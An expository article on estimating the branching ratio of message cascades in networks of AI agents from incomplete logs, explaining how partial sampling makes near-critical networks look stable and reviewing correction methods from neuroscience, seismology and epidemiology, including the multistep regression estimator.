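# Estimating how close networks of AI agents are to runaway cascades from partial logs

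## Cascades, branching ratios and partial logs

Networks of AI agents can produce cascades, in which one agent's message prompts other agents to write, and their messages prompt more. Whether a cascade dies out or keeps growing depends mostly on the branching ratio, the average number of further messages that one message directly triggers. Operators and outside overseers can try to estimate this ratio from logs, but a log often holds only part of the traffic, which usually makes the estimate too low.

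An agent here is a language model running in a loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report written for the Australian government, describes the loop as planning, acting through software tools, observing the outcome and repeating. An agent can also observe other agents' messages, so one message can trigger another.

A small company might run five agents, for sales, stock, purchasing, accounts and customer support. A customer emails, and the sales agent asks the stock agent whether an item is available. The stock agent answers. Supplies are low, so it also alerts the purchasing agent, which asks the accounts agent for money. The accounts agent approves the request, and the exchange ends.

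Each of those five messages is an event, meaning one countable act in the network. In other networks, an event might be a shared post or a neuron firing. The first message and the four that followed from it form a cascade, which neuroscientists call an avalanche. The customer's email prompted the first message, so that message has no parent among the agents' own messages and counts as external input. External input, written h, is the average number of events per time step triggered by something outside the network, such as a person, a timer or a data feed.

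The branching ratio, m, is the average number of messages that each message triggers. The sales agent's question triggered two messages, the alert triggered one, the request for money triggered one, and the other two triggered none. Five events therefore triggered four messages, so m = 0.8. One cascade is far too little to go on, and any finished cascade gives a figure below 1 because its first message has no parent. A longer record gives a better estimate. If the agents send 4,000 messages in a month and 800 of them have outside causes, the other 3,200 each have a parent in the network, and m is again 0.8. This method requires a record of every message and what triggered it.

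### The branching model

The usual model divides time into steps about as long as the generation time, the delay between an event and the events it directly triggers. If A(t) is the number of events in step t, then

expected A(t+1) = m × A(t) + h.

Under this equation, each current event produces m events in the next step on average, and the outside world adds h more. Wilting and Priesemann (2018), in *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems*, apply it to infectious diseases and firing neurons, and list bankruptcies and nuclear reactors among other systems it approximates. In its simplest form, each event produces a random number of new events, independently of every other event. Language-model agents may well break that assumption. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, found that an agent's chance of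 sharing a post depended on how many of its contacts had already shared it. For such a network, m is at best an average over many different situations.

Below m = 1 the network is subcritical. Each generation of a cascade is on average smaller than the one before, so cascades die out and activity settles around a steady level. At m = 1, the critical point, each event triggers one more on average. Every cascade still ends, but the average cascade size is infinite and expected activity grows by h at every step. Above 1 the network is supercritical and expected activity grows exponentially. Just above 1, most cascades still die out, and Wilting, Dehning and colleagues (2018) note in *Operating in a Reverberating Regime Enables Rapid Tuning of Network States* that runaway activity is rare there.

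A cascade can grow without limit only in the equation, not in a real deployment. Agent software normally has turn limits, timeouts, retry limits and budgets, which *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists among the bounds that end an agent's loop. If no bound covers the path, the loop can keep triggering calls indefinitely. In practice, then, a runaway cascade among agents is one that continues until something other than its own dynamics stops it.

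### Cascade size and steady activity

The average size of a cascade follows from adding up its generations. The first event triggers m events on average, those trigger m² between them, and generation k has an expected size of m to the power k, as Priesemann, Munk and Wibral (2009), in *Subsampling effects in neuronal avalanche distributions recorded in vivo*, put it. The total is

S = 1 + m + m² + m³ + …

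Multiplying both sides by m gives the same series without its first term, so S − mS = 1 and S = 1/(1−m). This holds only for m below 1, because otherwise the series has no finite sum.

*On the robustness of scale invariance in SOC models* reaches the same answer more quickly for simulated avalanches. A cascade of s events consists of one seed and s − 1 descendants. Those s events produce ms descendants on average, so s − 1 = ms, which gives s = 1/(1 − m). The company's agents, with m = 0.8, should produce cascades of five messages on average, which matches the 4,000 messages from 800 outside causes.

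If activity has settled, the expected number of events, A, is the same in the next step as in this one, so the model equation becomes A = mA + h, which gives A = h/(1−m). The factor 1/(1−m) appears again because h cascades start in each step and each eventually contributes 1/(1−m) events. Outside causes therefore account for a share 1 − m of all events. Wilting and Priesemann (2018) use this result in *Between perfectly critical and fully irregular* to ask how much of the brain's activity starts outside the recorded area.

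| Branching ratio m | Average cascade (events) | Steady activity if h = 10 (events per step) | Share started from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 20 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 0.98 | 50 | 500 | 2% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,000 | 1% |

Raising the branching ratio m from 0.98 to 0.99 adds one reply per hundred messages, which someone reading the messages would probably not notice. Yet it doubles both the average cascade, from 50 events to 100, and the steady traffic. Another rise of 0.01 brings the network to the critical point, m = 1. Changes of similar size have much less effect far from that point. Wilting, Dehning and colleagues calculate that going from 0.50 to 0.55 raises a network's sensitivity to outside input by about 11%, while going from 0.94 to 0.99 raises it sixfold. An error of a few hundredths in the estimate of m therefore matters most for near-critical networks, those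 with m just below 1.

*Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) roughly tests the size formula on real agents, using data from the first week of Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents post. Posts drew 5.57 direct replies on average and comments drew far fewer, so Eziz treated the post separately and divided 5.57 by 1 − 0.154, where 0.154 is a proxy for m based on how quickly threads thin out with depth. The result was about 6.6 comments per thread, compared with an observed 6.43. This is a consistency check and only a weak test of the formula, because both inputs come from the same threads as the observed figure.

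Traffic volume alone cannot replace an estimate of m, because a busy network may have a high m or just a lot of outside input. Working from a recording of a cat's visual cortex, Wilting and Priesemann simulated three networks with the same average activity of 290 events per step. In the first, m was 0 and all 290 events came from outside. In the second, m was 0.98 and the external input was 5.8 events per step. In the third, m was 0.9999 and an outside event arrived only about once in 34 steps. An operator who looked only at the average message count could not tell such networks apart.

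### How long a fluctuation lasts

The three networks differ in how long a busy spell takes to fade. If chance adds 100 extra events to one step, the expected excess is 100m in the next step, 100m² in the one after, and so on. The excess disappears almost at once when m is near 0 but lasts for many steps when m is near 1.

The autocorrelation time, τ = −Δt/ln m, measures this persistence, where Δt is the length of a time step and ln is the natural logarithm. For m = 0.98 and one-minute steps, τ is about 50 minutes, after which a little over a third of the excess remains. As m approaches 1, ln m approaches 0, so τ grows without limit, which physicists call critical slowing down.

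A value of m also means little without its step length. Wilting and Priesemann warn that dividing the same record into different steps changes m but not τ. An m of 0.98 from four-millisecond steps in a brain describes much less persistence in clock time than an m of 0.98 from one-minute steps in a message log.

### Ways a log can be partial

Subsampling means observing only some of a system's units or events. The sampling fraction, α, is the share of all events that reaches the log. Two logs with the same α can still be missing quite different events.

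An operator with 500 agents might log every message sent by 50 of them, chosen at random. Or the operator might log all 500 but keep each message with a probability of one in ten. If the agents are much alike, both methods capture about a tenth of the activity at any moment. Levina and Priesemann (2017), in *Subsampling scaling*, found that the two methods gave similar results in simulated networks where every unit has similar connections, but matched less well where activity spread only between neighbours. Agent networks may pose a further problem because a few busy agents can send most of the messages. A random sample of 50 agents may include or miss those few, whereas a random sample of messages catches some of what each of them sends.

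A random sample of a tenth of the messages keeps only about a hundredth of the pairs in which one message triggered the other, because both messages have to be in the sample. A reply whose parent is missing looks like external input.

A log may cover one platform completely and nothing outside it. Levina, Priesemann and Zierenberg (2022), in *Tackling the subsampling problem to infer collective properties from limited data*, call this window sampling. It captures every interaction inside the window, but the window may not resemble the rest of the network. This is probably the natural case for AI agents. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can emerge from interactions between agents that are beyond any single organisation's controls, and records are divided along similar lines. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a setting in which the company that supplies the model can log calls to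 it but not what the agent does elsewhere, while an outside authority can observe the agent's behaviour but not the model calls behind it. If a cascade leaves a platform by email and comes back an hour later, the platform's log will show two short cascades, the second apparently started from outside. Priesemann and colleagues described the same splitting in brain recordings, where activity can leave the recorded sites and re-enter them.

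A dashboard that counts messages per minute across the whole network is incomplete in the opposite way. Levina and colleagues call this coarse sampling, which can cover the full system but gives little insight into the interactions between its units. Such a dashboard still has some use because the equation above needs only totals, but it can't be used to check which message triggered which. A detailed log can also lack the relevant information. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) separates the logging of individual model and tool calls from the logging of communication between agents, and a system can log every call thoroughly without logging any of that communication.

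Real records have several of these faults at once. The Moltbook archive contains 38,166 posts but no comments for one period of 41.7 hours. Eziz thinks the likely cause is an interruption in the archive's coverage, but could not fully rule out that the agents had nearly stopped commenting. Investigators may also build a partial record on purpose by starting from one message and following its links outward, which Levina and colleagues call snowball sampling. This preserves local links well, but an investigator who starts from an incident will tend to find a large cascade, which is unrepresentative of the average.

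### Why neuroscientists met the problem early

Neuroscientists have dealt with extreme subsampling for as long as they have recorded from individual cells. A brain has up to 100 billion neurons. When Priesemann and colleagues raised the problem for cascades in 2009, they were recording from at most 16 microelectrodes in each of three monkeys. In 2017, Levina and Priesemann wrote that researchers could record about 100 neurons with millisecond precision, out of the thousands or millions that a cascade might reach. Their own recordings covered 58 units (each one cell, or a few that the electrode cannot separate) in cultured networks of roughly 50,000 neurons. *Grand challenges for systems neuroscience* reports that researchers have since sampled tens of thousands of neurons simultaneously in rodents, which is still a small part of a brain.

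Spending more time recording does not help much. Recording one group of neurons today and another tomorrow misses the cascades that run between them, and a longer recording of the same group captures more events but no more neurons. Electrodes take up space and disturb the tissue, so there is a physical limit to how many a brain can hold.

Epidemiologists face a similar problem with unreported infections. In neuroscience, the problem complicated tests of a prominent theory that the cortex operates at the critical point, with m = 1. Other researchers held that cortical neurons fire almost independently, with m near 0. The mathematics of critical systems assumed complete observation, but recordings captured only a small fraction of the neurons. Priesemann and colleagues showed with simulations that a critical system could look subcritical or supercritical when an observer sampled only a few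 sites. Wilting and Priesemann later showed that, for the branching model and related processes, partial sampling typically makes a system look more stable than it is, often by a wide margin.

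## Why partial logs make a near-critical network look safe

An analyst can estimate the branching ratio, m, from a log in two obvious ways. If the log records what triggered each message, the analyst can count the triggered ones. If it holds only totals per time step, the analyst can check how strongly activity in one step predicts activity in the next. Both methods work on a complete log, but both underestimate m when the log is a random sample of events.

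### Counting triggered events

Suppose each event reaches the log independently with probability α. A logged event directly triggers m further events on average, but an average of only αm of them reach the log. The analyst therefore mistakes αm for the branching ratio, which is m.

If each event triggers an average of m = 0.9 further events, a log that captures 10% of events gives an estimate for m of 0.09, and a 1% log gives 0.009. Replies whose parents are missing from the log also seem to have outside causes. In the 10% log, this makes 91% of events look externally caused, when the true share is 10%.

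This estimate can't exceed α while the network is subcritical. If an operator with a 10% log waits for the estimate to get close to 1, m will be close to 10 by then. An increase in m from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the average cascade size but only moves the estimate from 0.098 to 0.099.

An operator who knows α can correct the estimate of m by dividing it by α, but must know α precisely. If the count gives 0.099 and the operator believes that 11% of messages reach the log when 10% do, the corrected m is 0.90 instead of 0.99, and the implied average cascade is 10 events instead of 100. The correction also assumes that messages are lost independently. A logger that drops everything for a minute whenever a server is overloaded tends to lose or keep a message and its reply together, so dividing by α gives too high a figure.

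### The lag-one estimate

The lag-one estimate needs no record of what triggered what. It is the slope of a regression that predicts activity in one step from activity in the step before, which equals the covariance between neighbouring steps divided by the variance of activity. A is the true activity and a is the logged activity. In a complete log, the covariance is m × Var[A], so the slope is m.

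Sampling shrinks the covariance and the variance by different amounts. Logged activity is on average α times true activity, so the covariance between two steps shrinks by α². The luck of which events reach the log adds nothing to it, because the luck in one step is unrelated to the luck in the next. The same luck does add to the variance within each step. The slope is therefore

lag-one estimate = bm, where b = α²Var[A]/Var[a].

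Wilting and Priesemann prove this for any subcritical, stationary network, provided that logged activity is on average proportional to true activity and that the sampling doesn't change over time or affect the network.

If each event reaches the log independently, Var[a] has two parts. One is the real fluctuation, scaled down to α²Var[A]. The other is the sampling noise, α(1−α) times the mean of A, which is the ordinary variance of a binomial count. Let F be the variance of A divided by its mean. Dividing the top and bottom of b by α times the mean leaves

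b = αF/(αF + 1 − α).

F depends on how much the number of events triggered varies from one event to another. The simplest assumption is that this number, and the number of events arriving from outside per step, both follow Poisson distributions, whose variance equals their mean. The variance in the next step is then m²Var[A], carried over from the current step, plus new variance equal to the mean activity. In a steady state the variance is the same in both steps, so Var[A] = m²Var[A] + mean. Solving for F = Var[A]/mean gives F = 1/(1−m²).

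For m = 0.9, F is 1/0.19, or about 5.26. If the network averages 100 events per step, the true variance is 526. A 10% log contains 10 events per step on average. Real fluctuations contribute 0.1² × 526 = 5.26 to its variance, and sampling noise contributes 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9. The share from real fluctuations, b, is therefore 5.26/14.26, or 0.37, and the lag-one estimate of m is 0.37 × 0.9 = 0.33. In a 1% log, the two contributions are 0.053 and 0.99. Almost all the variation is sampling noise, so b is about 0.05 and the estimate is 0.045.

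A busier network would give the same answers, because the real variance and the sampling noise both grow in proportion to the mean.

Wilting and Priesemann found nearly the same figures by simulation. They ran a network of 10,000 units with m = 0.9 and estimated m by regression from the activity of a random subset. Sampling 10% of the units gave 0.312, and sampling 1% gave 0.047. With m = 0.99, samples of 100 units, 10 units and one unit gave 0.37, 0.1 and 0.02. The Poisson formula gives 0.33, 0.05 and 0.005 for these samples, so it is too low by factors of about two and four for the two smallest. The error hardly matters to an operator, because all three simulated estimates imply average cascades of fewer than two events when the true average is 100.

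The bias also appears in networks that don't follow the branching model exactly. Wilting and Priesemann found the predicted underestimate in the Bak–Tang–Wiesenfeld model, a grid of units in which activity spreads by a fixed rule instead of by chance and each unit's activity depends on many past steps. They also tested weekly measles reports from Germany, which they expected to be nearly complete. When they deleted reports at random, the lag-one estimate fell far below its value for the full series.

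The table gives both estimates for random logs under the Poisson assumption.

| True m | Count, 10% log | Lag-one, 50% log | Lag-one, 10% log | Lag-one, 1% log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.007 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.045 |
| 0.98 | 0.098 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.099 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.33 |

The same lag-one estimate of 0.33 could come from a 10% log of a network with m = 0.9, a 1% log of one with m = 0.99, or a complete log of one with m = 0.33.

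Unlike the count, the lag-one estimate does approach the true value as m approaches 1, because fluctuations in a near-critical network are large enough to stand out from the sampling noise. But it stays too low until m is very close to 1. With a 10% log, the estimate reaches 0.9 only when m is about 0.994, and the average cascade then contains about 170 events, not the 10 that 0.9 would imply. Even with half the events logged, the estimate is 0.97 when m is 0.99, which cuts the implied average cascade from 100 events to 34.

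For networks of AI agents, the Poisson assumption may well overstate how much a partial log underestimates m. A message to a busy channel can set off dozens of replies while most messages set off none, and this unevenness raises F. If m is 0.9 but the variance in the number of events each event triggers is 10 instead of 0.9, F is about 53 and a 10% log gives an estimate of 0.77 instead of 0.33. The estimate is still too low, and an operator who didn't know F would not know by how much.

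### Longer records and scaled-up counts

A longer record does not correct the lag-one estimate, which varies less with more data but still settles at bm rather than m. Wilting and Priesemann's simulations ran for ten million steps by default, which would be 19 years of one-minute steps. A long record can even make the wrong answer look more trustworthy, because the error bar around 0.33 shrinks.

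Scaling up the counts does not help either. If an operator with a 10% log multiplies every count by ten, the average comes out right, but both axes of the regression stretch equally, so the slope stays at 0.33. The sampling noise is also scaled up, and in the example above the scaled series has a variance of 1,426 instead of the true 526. Calculating the external input from the correct average and the wrong slope then gives 67 events per step instead of 10.

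An operator who knows α and is confident that the sampling is independent can correct the slope properly. Let f be the variance of the logged counts divided by their mean. Then f = αF + 1 − α, so b = 1 − (1−α)/f, and dividing the slope by b recovers m. In the 10% log, f is 1.43 and the correction is fairly stable. In the 1% log, f is only 1.043, and measuring it 0.01 too high or too low moves the corrected m from 0.90 to 0.76 or 1.10, respectively. The multistep regression estimator avoids this problem because it doesn't need b.

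### Undetected earthquakes

Seismologists face a version of this problem in which the missing events are not a random sample, because instruments miss the smallest earthquakes. Those small earthquakes can trigger larger ones. The standard model, the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model, is a Hawkes process in which each earthquake temporarily raises the rate of later ones. The external input is background earthquakes driven by plate tectonics.

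Analysts fitting this model routinely assumed that the smallest earthquake in their catalogue was the smallest one able to trigger others. Sornette and Werner objected to this assumption in *Apparent Clustering and Apparent Background Earthquakes Biased by Undetected Seismicity* (2005). If smaller earthquakes also trigger others, the fitted branching ratio is too low and the background rate too high.

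The apparent branching ratio in an earthquake catalogue is the true ratio multiplied by the share of all triggering that comes from detected earthquakes. This share is much larger than the share of earthquakes detected, because the detected earthquakes are the big ones, which trigger more. In a log that records a random fraction α of events, the logged events' share of triggering is also α.

The arithmetic is simplest if larger earthquakes trigger more in exact proportion to their rarity, so that magnitude bands of equal width do equal amounts of triggering. The share of triggering done by detected earthquakes is then the fraction of the magnitude range that the instruments cover. Suppose earthquakes from magnitude −5 to 8 can trigger others (the scale is logarithmic, so very small earthquakes have negative magnitudes), and instruments detect only those above 3. The instruments cover 5 of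 the 13 units, so a true ratio of 0.9 appears as 0.9 × 5/13, or about 0.35.

Sornette and Werner applied this to an earlier finding that 55% of earthquakes above magnitude 3 were aftershocks. They put the true figure nearer 75%, with earthquakes down to magnitude 1.2 able to trigger others. On those numbers, only about 1.6% of the earthquakes that can trigger others are above magnitude 3, yet leaving out the rest lowers the measured branching ratio only from 0.75 to 0.55. Counting triggered events in a random 1.6% sample would lower it to 0.012. Which events a log omits can therefore matter far more than how many. A log that covers the few agents that do most of the triggering might give a decent count from a small share of the traffic, but the operator would have to know what share of the triggering those agents do.

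To account for undetected earthquakes, Sornette and Werner had to assume that the laws for how common earthquakes of each size are, and how many others they trigger, also hold below the detection threshold. They assumed this was true down to a cut-off magnitude, where triggering stops, and they had four estimates of that cut-off. When they corrected another study's apparent ratio of 0.45, the result ranged from 0.45 to 0.80, depending on which estimate they used.

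The cut-off can't be left out either. *The clock advance description of the Epidemic Type Aftershock Sequence (ETAS) model* (2025) explains that without one the branching ratio is infinite, because each earthquake triggers an unlimited number of tiny ones. It proposes measuring total triggering capacity instead of counting earthquakes. Messages between agents don't get endlessly smaller, but a milder form of the problem remains, because an analyst who counts every tool call as an event will get a different m from one who counts only messages.

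### Links that nobody observed

Tracing cascades through their missing events would give a better estimate. Saichev and Sornette's *Renormalization of the ETAS branching model of triggered seismicity* calculates the apparent branching ratio when each detected earthquake counts as the offspring of its nearest detected ancestor, however many undetected earthquakes lie between them. For a log that records a random fraction α of events, the result is αm/(1 − m(1−α)), where m is the true branching ratio. With α = 10%, a true m of 0.9 gives 0.47 instead of 0.09, and 0.99 gives 0.91. The estimate is still too low below the critical point, but it is exactly 1 when m = 1. A message log could support this calculation only if it recorded ancestry in a way that still linked each message to its nearest logged ancestor when the messages between them were missing.

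Earthquake catalogues don't record which earthquake triggered which, so seismologists have to infer it from times, places and magnitudes. Sornette and Utkin tested two methods of doing this on simulated sequences with known triggers (*Limits of Declustering Methods for Disentangling Exogenous from Endogenous Events*, 2009). Both methods generally estimated the branching ratio badly, and missing events were not the main reason. An operator who guesses each message's trigger from its timing should probably expect similar trouble, even with a complete log.

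Missing events also affect inferred links differently from recorded ones. Li, Sornette and colleagues (2024) make this objection to the 2005 correction in *Revisiting Seismicity Criticality*. The fitting procedure depends on how tightly earthquakes cluster in space and time, not on which earthquake triggered which. An earthquake whose parent went undetected may still be clustered with detected relatives, and the procedure may then correctly treat it as triggered. The estimated branching ratio therefore falls less than Sornette and Werner predicted. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) describes a related error, in which the descendants of undetected earthquakes may be attributed to larger, detected ones, making those look more productive than they are.

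### Extrapolating from what is missing

For their own correction, Li and colleagues deliberately removed more earthquakes from a catalogue and measured how the estimate changed. They started at the lowest magnitude above which they judged the catalogue complete, such as 3.5 in California, then raised the cut-off in steps, discarding every earthquake below it and refitting the model each time. The apparent branching ratio fell as the cut-off rose. They fitted a curve to this fall and extended it towards smaller magnitudes, where it flattens out. They took the level at which it flattens as the branching ratio corrected for undetected earthquakes.

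They then corrected for earthquakes outside the region or period of the catalogue, which can also be the missing parents or offspring of recorded ones. For each of a range of true ratios, they simulated 100 catalogues covering the same area and years and measured how far the apparent ratio fell below the true one. This correction raised the estimates by about 0.04 to 0.06. The final estimates were 0.71–0.74 for California, 0.75–0.77 for New Zealand and 0.79–0.84 for a region of Sichuan and Yunnan in China. An earlier global estimate was 0.45. Li and colleagues attribute that low figure to its cut-off at magnitude 5, which left out many earthquakes that trigger others.

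Instead of assuming physical laws, this method assumes that a curve stays flat below the smallest magnitude anyone can check, which means that earthquakes smaller than the point where it flattens trigger almost nothing. Li and colleagues put that point at around magnitude 4 in California, 3 in New Zealand and 2 in the Chinese region, while Sornette and Werner's example had put it at 1.2. The two papers use different catalogues and methods, though Sornette is an author of both. Their corrections give similar branching ratios but differ on which unseen earthquakes matter, so the similar ratios are less reassuring than they look.

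Li and colleagues argue that the fitting procedure is rather insensitive to missing parents. If so, that might also explain why the curve flattens, even if smaller earthquakes do trigger others. Their error bars, at most about ±0.02, don't cover this possibility. They treated the extrapolation as having no uncertainty, so the bars reflect only the correction for boundaries.

The corrected range has nonetheless become a reference point in the field. *Non-normal amplification in multitype Hawkes-ETAS models of earthquake triggering* (2026) cites values of about 0.70–0.85 and uses 0.75 as a representative figure in its examples, but notes that other recent analyses treat anything from 0.7 to 1 as typical. For an operator, 0.7 to 1 would still be a wide range, because cascades average about three events at 0.7 and have no finite average size at 1.

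An operator could likewise degrade a log on purpose. This might work for a log with something like a detection threshold, such as one that keeps only messages above a certain cost or severity. The operator could raise the threshold, measure how the estimate falls, and extrapolate back to a complete log. This assumes that messages below the original threshold follow the same trend.

If the log is a random sample, discarding more messages and counting again gives no information about m. Discarding half of the remaining messages halves the count estimate whatever m is, so the estimate never plateaus. Comparing regression slopes at different time lags does give information about m, because the sampling shrinks the slope by the same factor b at every lag.

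## The multistep regression estimator

The multistep regression (MR) estimator relies on the fact that a burst of activity in a network fades at the same rate whether an observer sees every event or one in a hundred. An analyst runs many regressions, predicting activity one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, instead of a single regression between neighbouring time steps. The analyst then estimates the branching ratio, m, from how quickly the slopes fall as the number of steps increases. Wilting and Priesemann introduced the method in 2018 and proved that, given a long enough record, it recovers the true m from a random sample of events.

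The idea of regressing over many lags came from a study of synapses, the junctions between neurons. In *Synaptic Size Dynamics as an Effectively Stochastic Process*, Statman, Kaufman and colleagues (2014) measured the sizes of 1,087 synapses every half hour to see how well each size predicted the next. Over half an hour, measurement noise obscured the real changes, so they ran regressions over lags of 1 to 48 steps and fitted the slopes to successive powers of a single number, 0.9923. Fitting half of the data gave 0.9925, which predicted the slopes in the other half well. A partial log is also a noisy measurement, of a network's total activity, and the same method works.

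### Why every slope shrinks by the same factor

In a complete log, expected activity one step ahead is mA(t) + h. Applying the equation twice gives

expected A(t+2) = m(mA(t) + h) + h = m²A(t) + h(1 + m),

and applying it k times gives

expected A(t+k) = m^k A(t) + h(1 − m^k)/(1 − m).

The last term is a constant, so a regression of activity k steps ahead on current activity has a slope of m^k, and the covariance between A(t) and A(t+k) is m^k × Var[A].

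Now suppose that the log is partial, and that expected logged activity is αA(t) + β. The constant β allows for a steady trickle of unrelated entries, such as status messages from the logger itself. A constant doesn't covary with anything, so β drops out. As with neighbouring steps, random sampling multiplies the covariance by α², whatever the lag. Dividing by the variance of the logged counts, Var[a], gives the slope at lag k:

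r_k = α² m^k Var[A]/Var[a] = b·m^k.

The factor b also shrinks the lag-one estimate. It is the same at every lag, so dividing any slope by the one before it cancels b and leaves m.

Lag zero is the exception, because regressing any count on itself gives a slope of exactly 1, so r_0 is always 1. In a partial log, the slopes drop from 1 to bm in the first step and then shrink by a factor of m per step. The lag-one estimate is too low because it treats the whole first drop as fading activity.

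In the earlier example, with m = 0.9 and a 1% log, b is about 0.05. The slopes are 0.045 at lag 1, 0.041 at lag 2 and 0.018 at lag 10. They shrink by a factor of 0.9 per lag, which matches m, so the slope at lag 10 is 0.9^9, or 0.39, times the slope at lag 1. The size of the slopes alone would wrongly suggest a network in which events rarely trigger other events.

Extra lags also separate the three networks that all gave a lag-one estimate of 0.33.

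| True m | Share of events logged | Slope at lag 1 | Slope at lag 2 | Slope at lag 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 100% | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.00002 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

These values are exact, but slopes from a real log contain chance errors. With 10,000 time steps, the error on a small slope is about 0.01, which is larger than the difference between 0.045 and 0.041. Analysts therefore fit a curve through many slopes instead of dividing one by another.

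The derivation does not require the number of events that each event triggers to follow a Poisson distribution. Uneven triggering changes b but not the decay, as long as the variance of that number is finite. The analyst also does not need to know α or the size of the network.

### What the proof assumes

The network has to meet two conditions. Expected activity in the next step must be a linear function of current activity, with the same slope m in quiet and busy periods. Agents that reply less when a channel is crowded would break this condition. Activity must also be stationary, with a finite mean and variance, which rules out m of 1 or more.

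Wilting and Priesemann also define exactly what they mean by sampling:

- Expected logged activity is αA(t) + β, and the sampling rule stays the same throughout the record.
- Whatever chance adds to or removes from the log in one step is independent of what it does in any other step.
- Logging doesn't influence the network.

The last two are easy to miss. A logging outage that lasts several steps produces related errors in neighbouring counts. A filter that blocks some of the messages it logs changes the activity it measures.

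The proof for partial logs covers only stationary networks below the critical point, m = 1. For m of 1 or more, Wilting and Priesemann rely on simulations, in which the estimator still worked.

The linear equation also contains an assumption about timing, which is that every triggered event arrives exactly one step after its trigger. Bracher and Held (2020), in *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models*, show what happens without it. They studied underreported disease counts and likewise found that random underreporting shrinks the correlations at all lags by one constant factor. But in their model, new infections can follow an infection after one step, two steps or more, with longer delays becoming steadily rarer. If the average delay is g steps, their formulas imply that the slopes shrink at each step by a factor of

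1 − (1 − m)/g.

This factor equals m only when g is 1. If m is 0.9 and replies take five steps on average, the factor is 0.98, and an analyst who mistook it for m would expect cascades of 50 events instead of 10. The factor still reaches 1 exactly when m does, so the critical point doesn't move, but the network looks closer to it than it is. Steps that are too long make the network look farther from the critical point than it is.

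Bracher and Held also conclude that their model can't be fitted without outside knowledge of the share of cases reported. The MR estimator can work without α because the analyst supplies the generation time, whereas Bracher and Held leave the delays unknown as well. When the delays are unknown, a decay of 0.98 per step could mean m = 0.98 with one-step delays or m = 0.9 with five-step delays.

### From a log to an estimate

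Spitzner, Dehning and colleagues (2020), in *MR. Estimator, a toolbox to determine intrinsic timescales from subsampled spiking activity*, describe a free software package for the method, but its core is simple enough to program by hand. An analyst would go through these steps:

1. Choose a time step close to the generation time. For neurons, Wilting and Priesemann used four milliseconds, roughly the time a signal takes to pass from one neuron to the next.
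2. Count the logged events in each step, including the steps with none. Events from all the logged agents go into one series, and it doesn't matter which agent produced which event.
3. For each lag k, pair every count with the count k steps later and fit a straight line, with an intercept, by least squares. The slope is r_k. A record of T steps provides T − k pairs.
4. Choose the largest lag, which should be several times the autocorrelation time, τ. For m = 0.9, τ is 9.5 steps, so 50 lags would be reasonable.
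5. Find the values of b and m that minimise the sum of squared differences between the slopes and the curve b·m^k.
6. Compute error bars.
7. Test whether the slopes really look like those of a stationary branching process, and reject the estimate if they don't.

The right choice of largest lag depends on τ, which the analyst doesn't know until the curve is fitted. Too few lags leave out the tail of the decay, while too many add slopes that are mostly noise, and Spitzner and colleagues warn that the fit may then follow the noise. Wilting and Priesemann used from 150 lags (0.6 seconds) for a cat to 2,500 (10 seconds) for rats. An operator would probably have to try a few values and check that the estimate doesn't change much.

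Statman and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of their slopes, which is simpler than fitting a curve. This may not work with a sparse log, because noise can make small slopes negative, and negative numbers have no logarithm.

m depends on the step length in a known way, so re-estimating it with a different step checks the result. *Dynamics and Potential Significance of Spontaneous Activity in the Habenula*, a study of a small brain region, re-estimated m from the same recordings with increasingly long steps. Apart from three outliers, m fell roughly as the theory predicts.

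### Error bars and rejection tests

The slopes at neighbouring lags come from almost the same data, so their errors are correlated. Standard bootstrap methods that treat the slopes as independent produce error bars that are too narrow. Wilting and Priesemann simulated 100 networks with the estimated m, matching the real record's length, average logged activity and number of sampled units. They then estimated m in each simulation and used the spread of the results to set the error bars. The estimate doesn't require the network's size, but the simulations do, and Wilting and Priesemann set it to 10,000 units. The simulations also assume that the branching model is correct, so the error bars include random variation but not any error from using the wrong model.

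The rejection tests are meant to catch records that break the assumptions, mostly because external input changed. Such changes usually make the estimate of m too high.

| What the analyst compares | Reject the estimate if | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| The curve b·m^k with and without an added constant | The constant cuts the squared error by more than half | A temporary rise in external input |
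| The values of τ from those two fits | They differ by more than twice the smaller value | A steady climb in external input |
| The curve with a straight line | The straight line fits better | A sudden jump in external input, or too short a record |
| The average slope with zero | It is not clearly above zero, yet the slopes show a trend | No branching process with a constant m fits |

The last test addresses an ambiguity in flat slopes. The slopes scatter around zero at every lag if m is 0, but they also look flat, only slightly above zero, if m is close to 1 and the log is very sparse. The fitting procedure can't reliably distinguish these cases. When b is 0, every value of m fits equally well, so the software may return whichever value its search started near.

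Wilting and Priesemann therefore check whether the average slope is significantly above zero. If it isn't, and the slopes show no trend with lag, they accept m = 0. They set the significance level at 0.1 instead of the usual, stricter 0.05 because they would rather detect cascades that aren't there than miss a network prone to large ones. Someone monitoring AI agents for safety would presumably make the same choice.

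In simulations, the tests accepted stationary networks with m = 0.98 and m = 0, and rejected networks whose external input rose temporarily, climbed steadily or jumped. The tests were designed to catch these patterns, so the result is encouraging but is weak evidence of how they handle other kinds of change. *Characterizing spreading dynamics of subsampled systems with non-stationary external input* (2020) extends the estimator to some cases of changing input, so in those cases an analyst does not have to discard the record.

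### What the estimate leaves unknown

The method returns b and m, and b depends on both the sampling fraction and the size of the fluctuations. Suppose the 1% log with m = 0.9 comes from a network that averages 100 events per step, where the number of events each event triggers follows a Poisson distribution. A 0.1% log from a network with the same m but ten times as many events per step would have practically identical slopes if triggering were much less even (a variance of 10 instead of 0.9). Both logs would also average one event per step. The estimator gives the right m for both, but the slopes and the average count aren't enough to tell the two logs apart.

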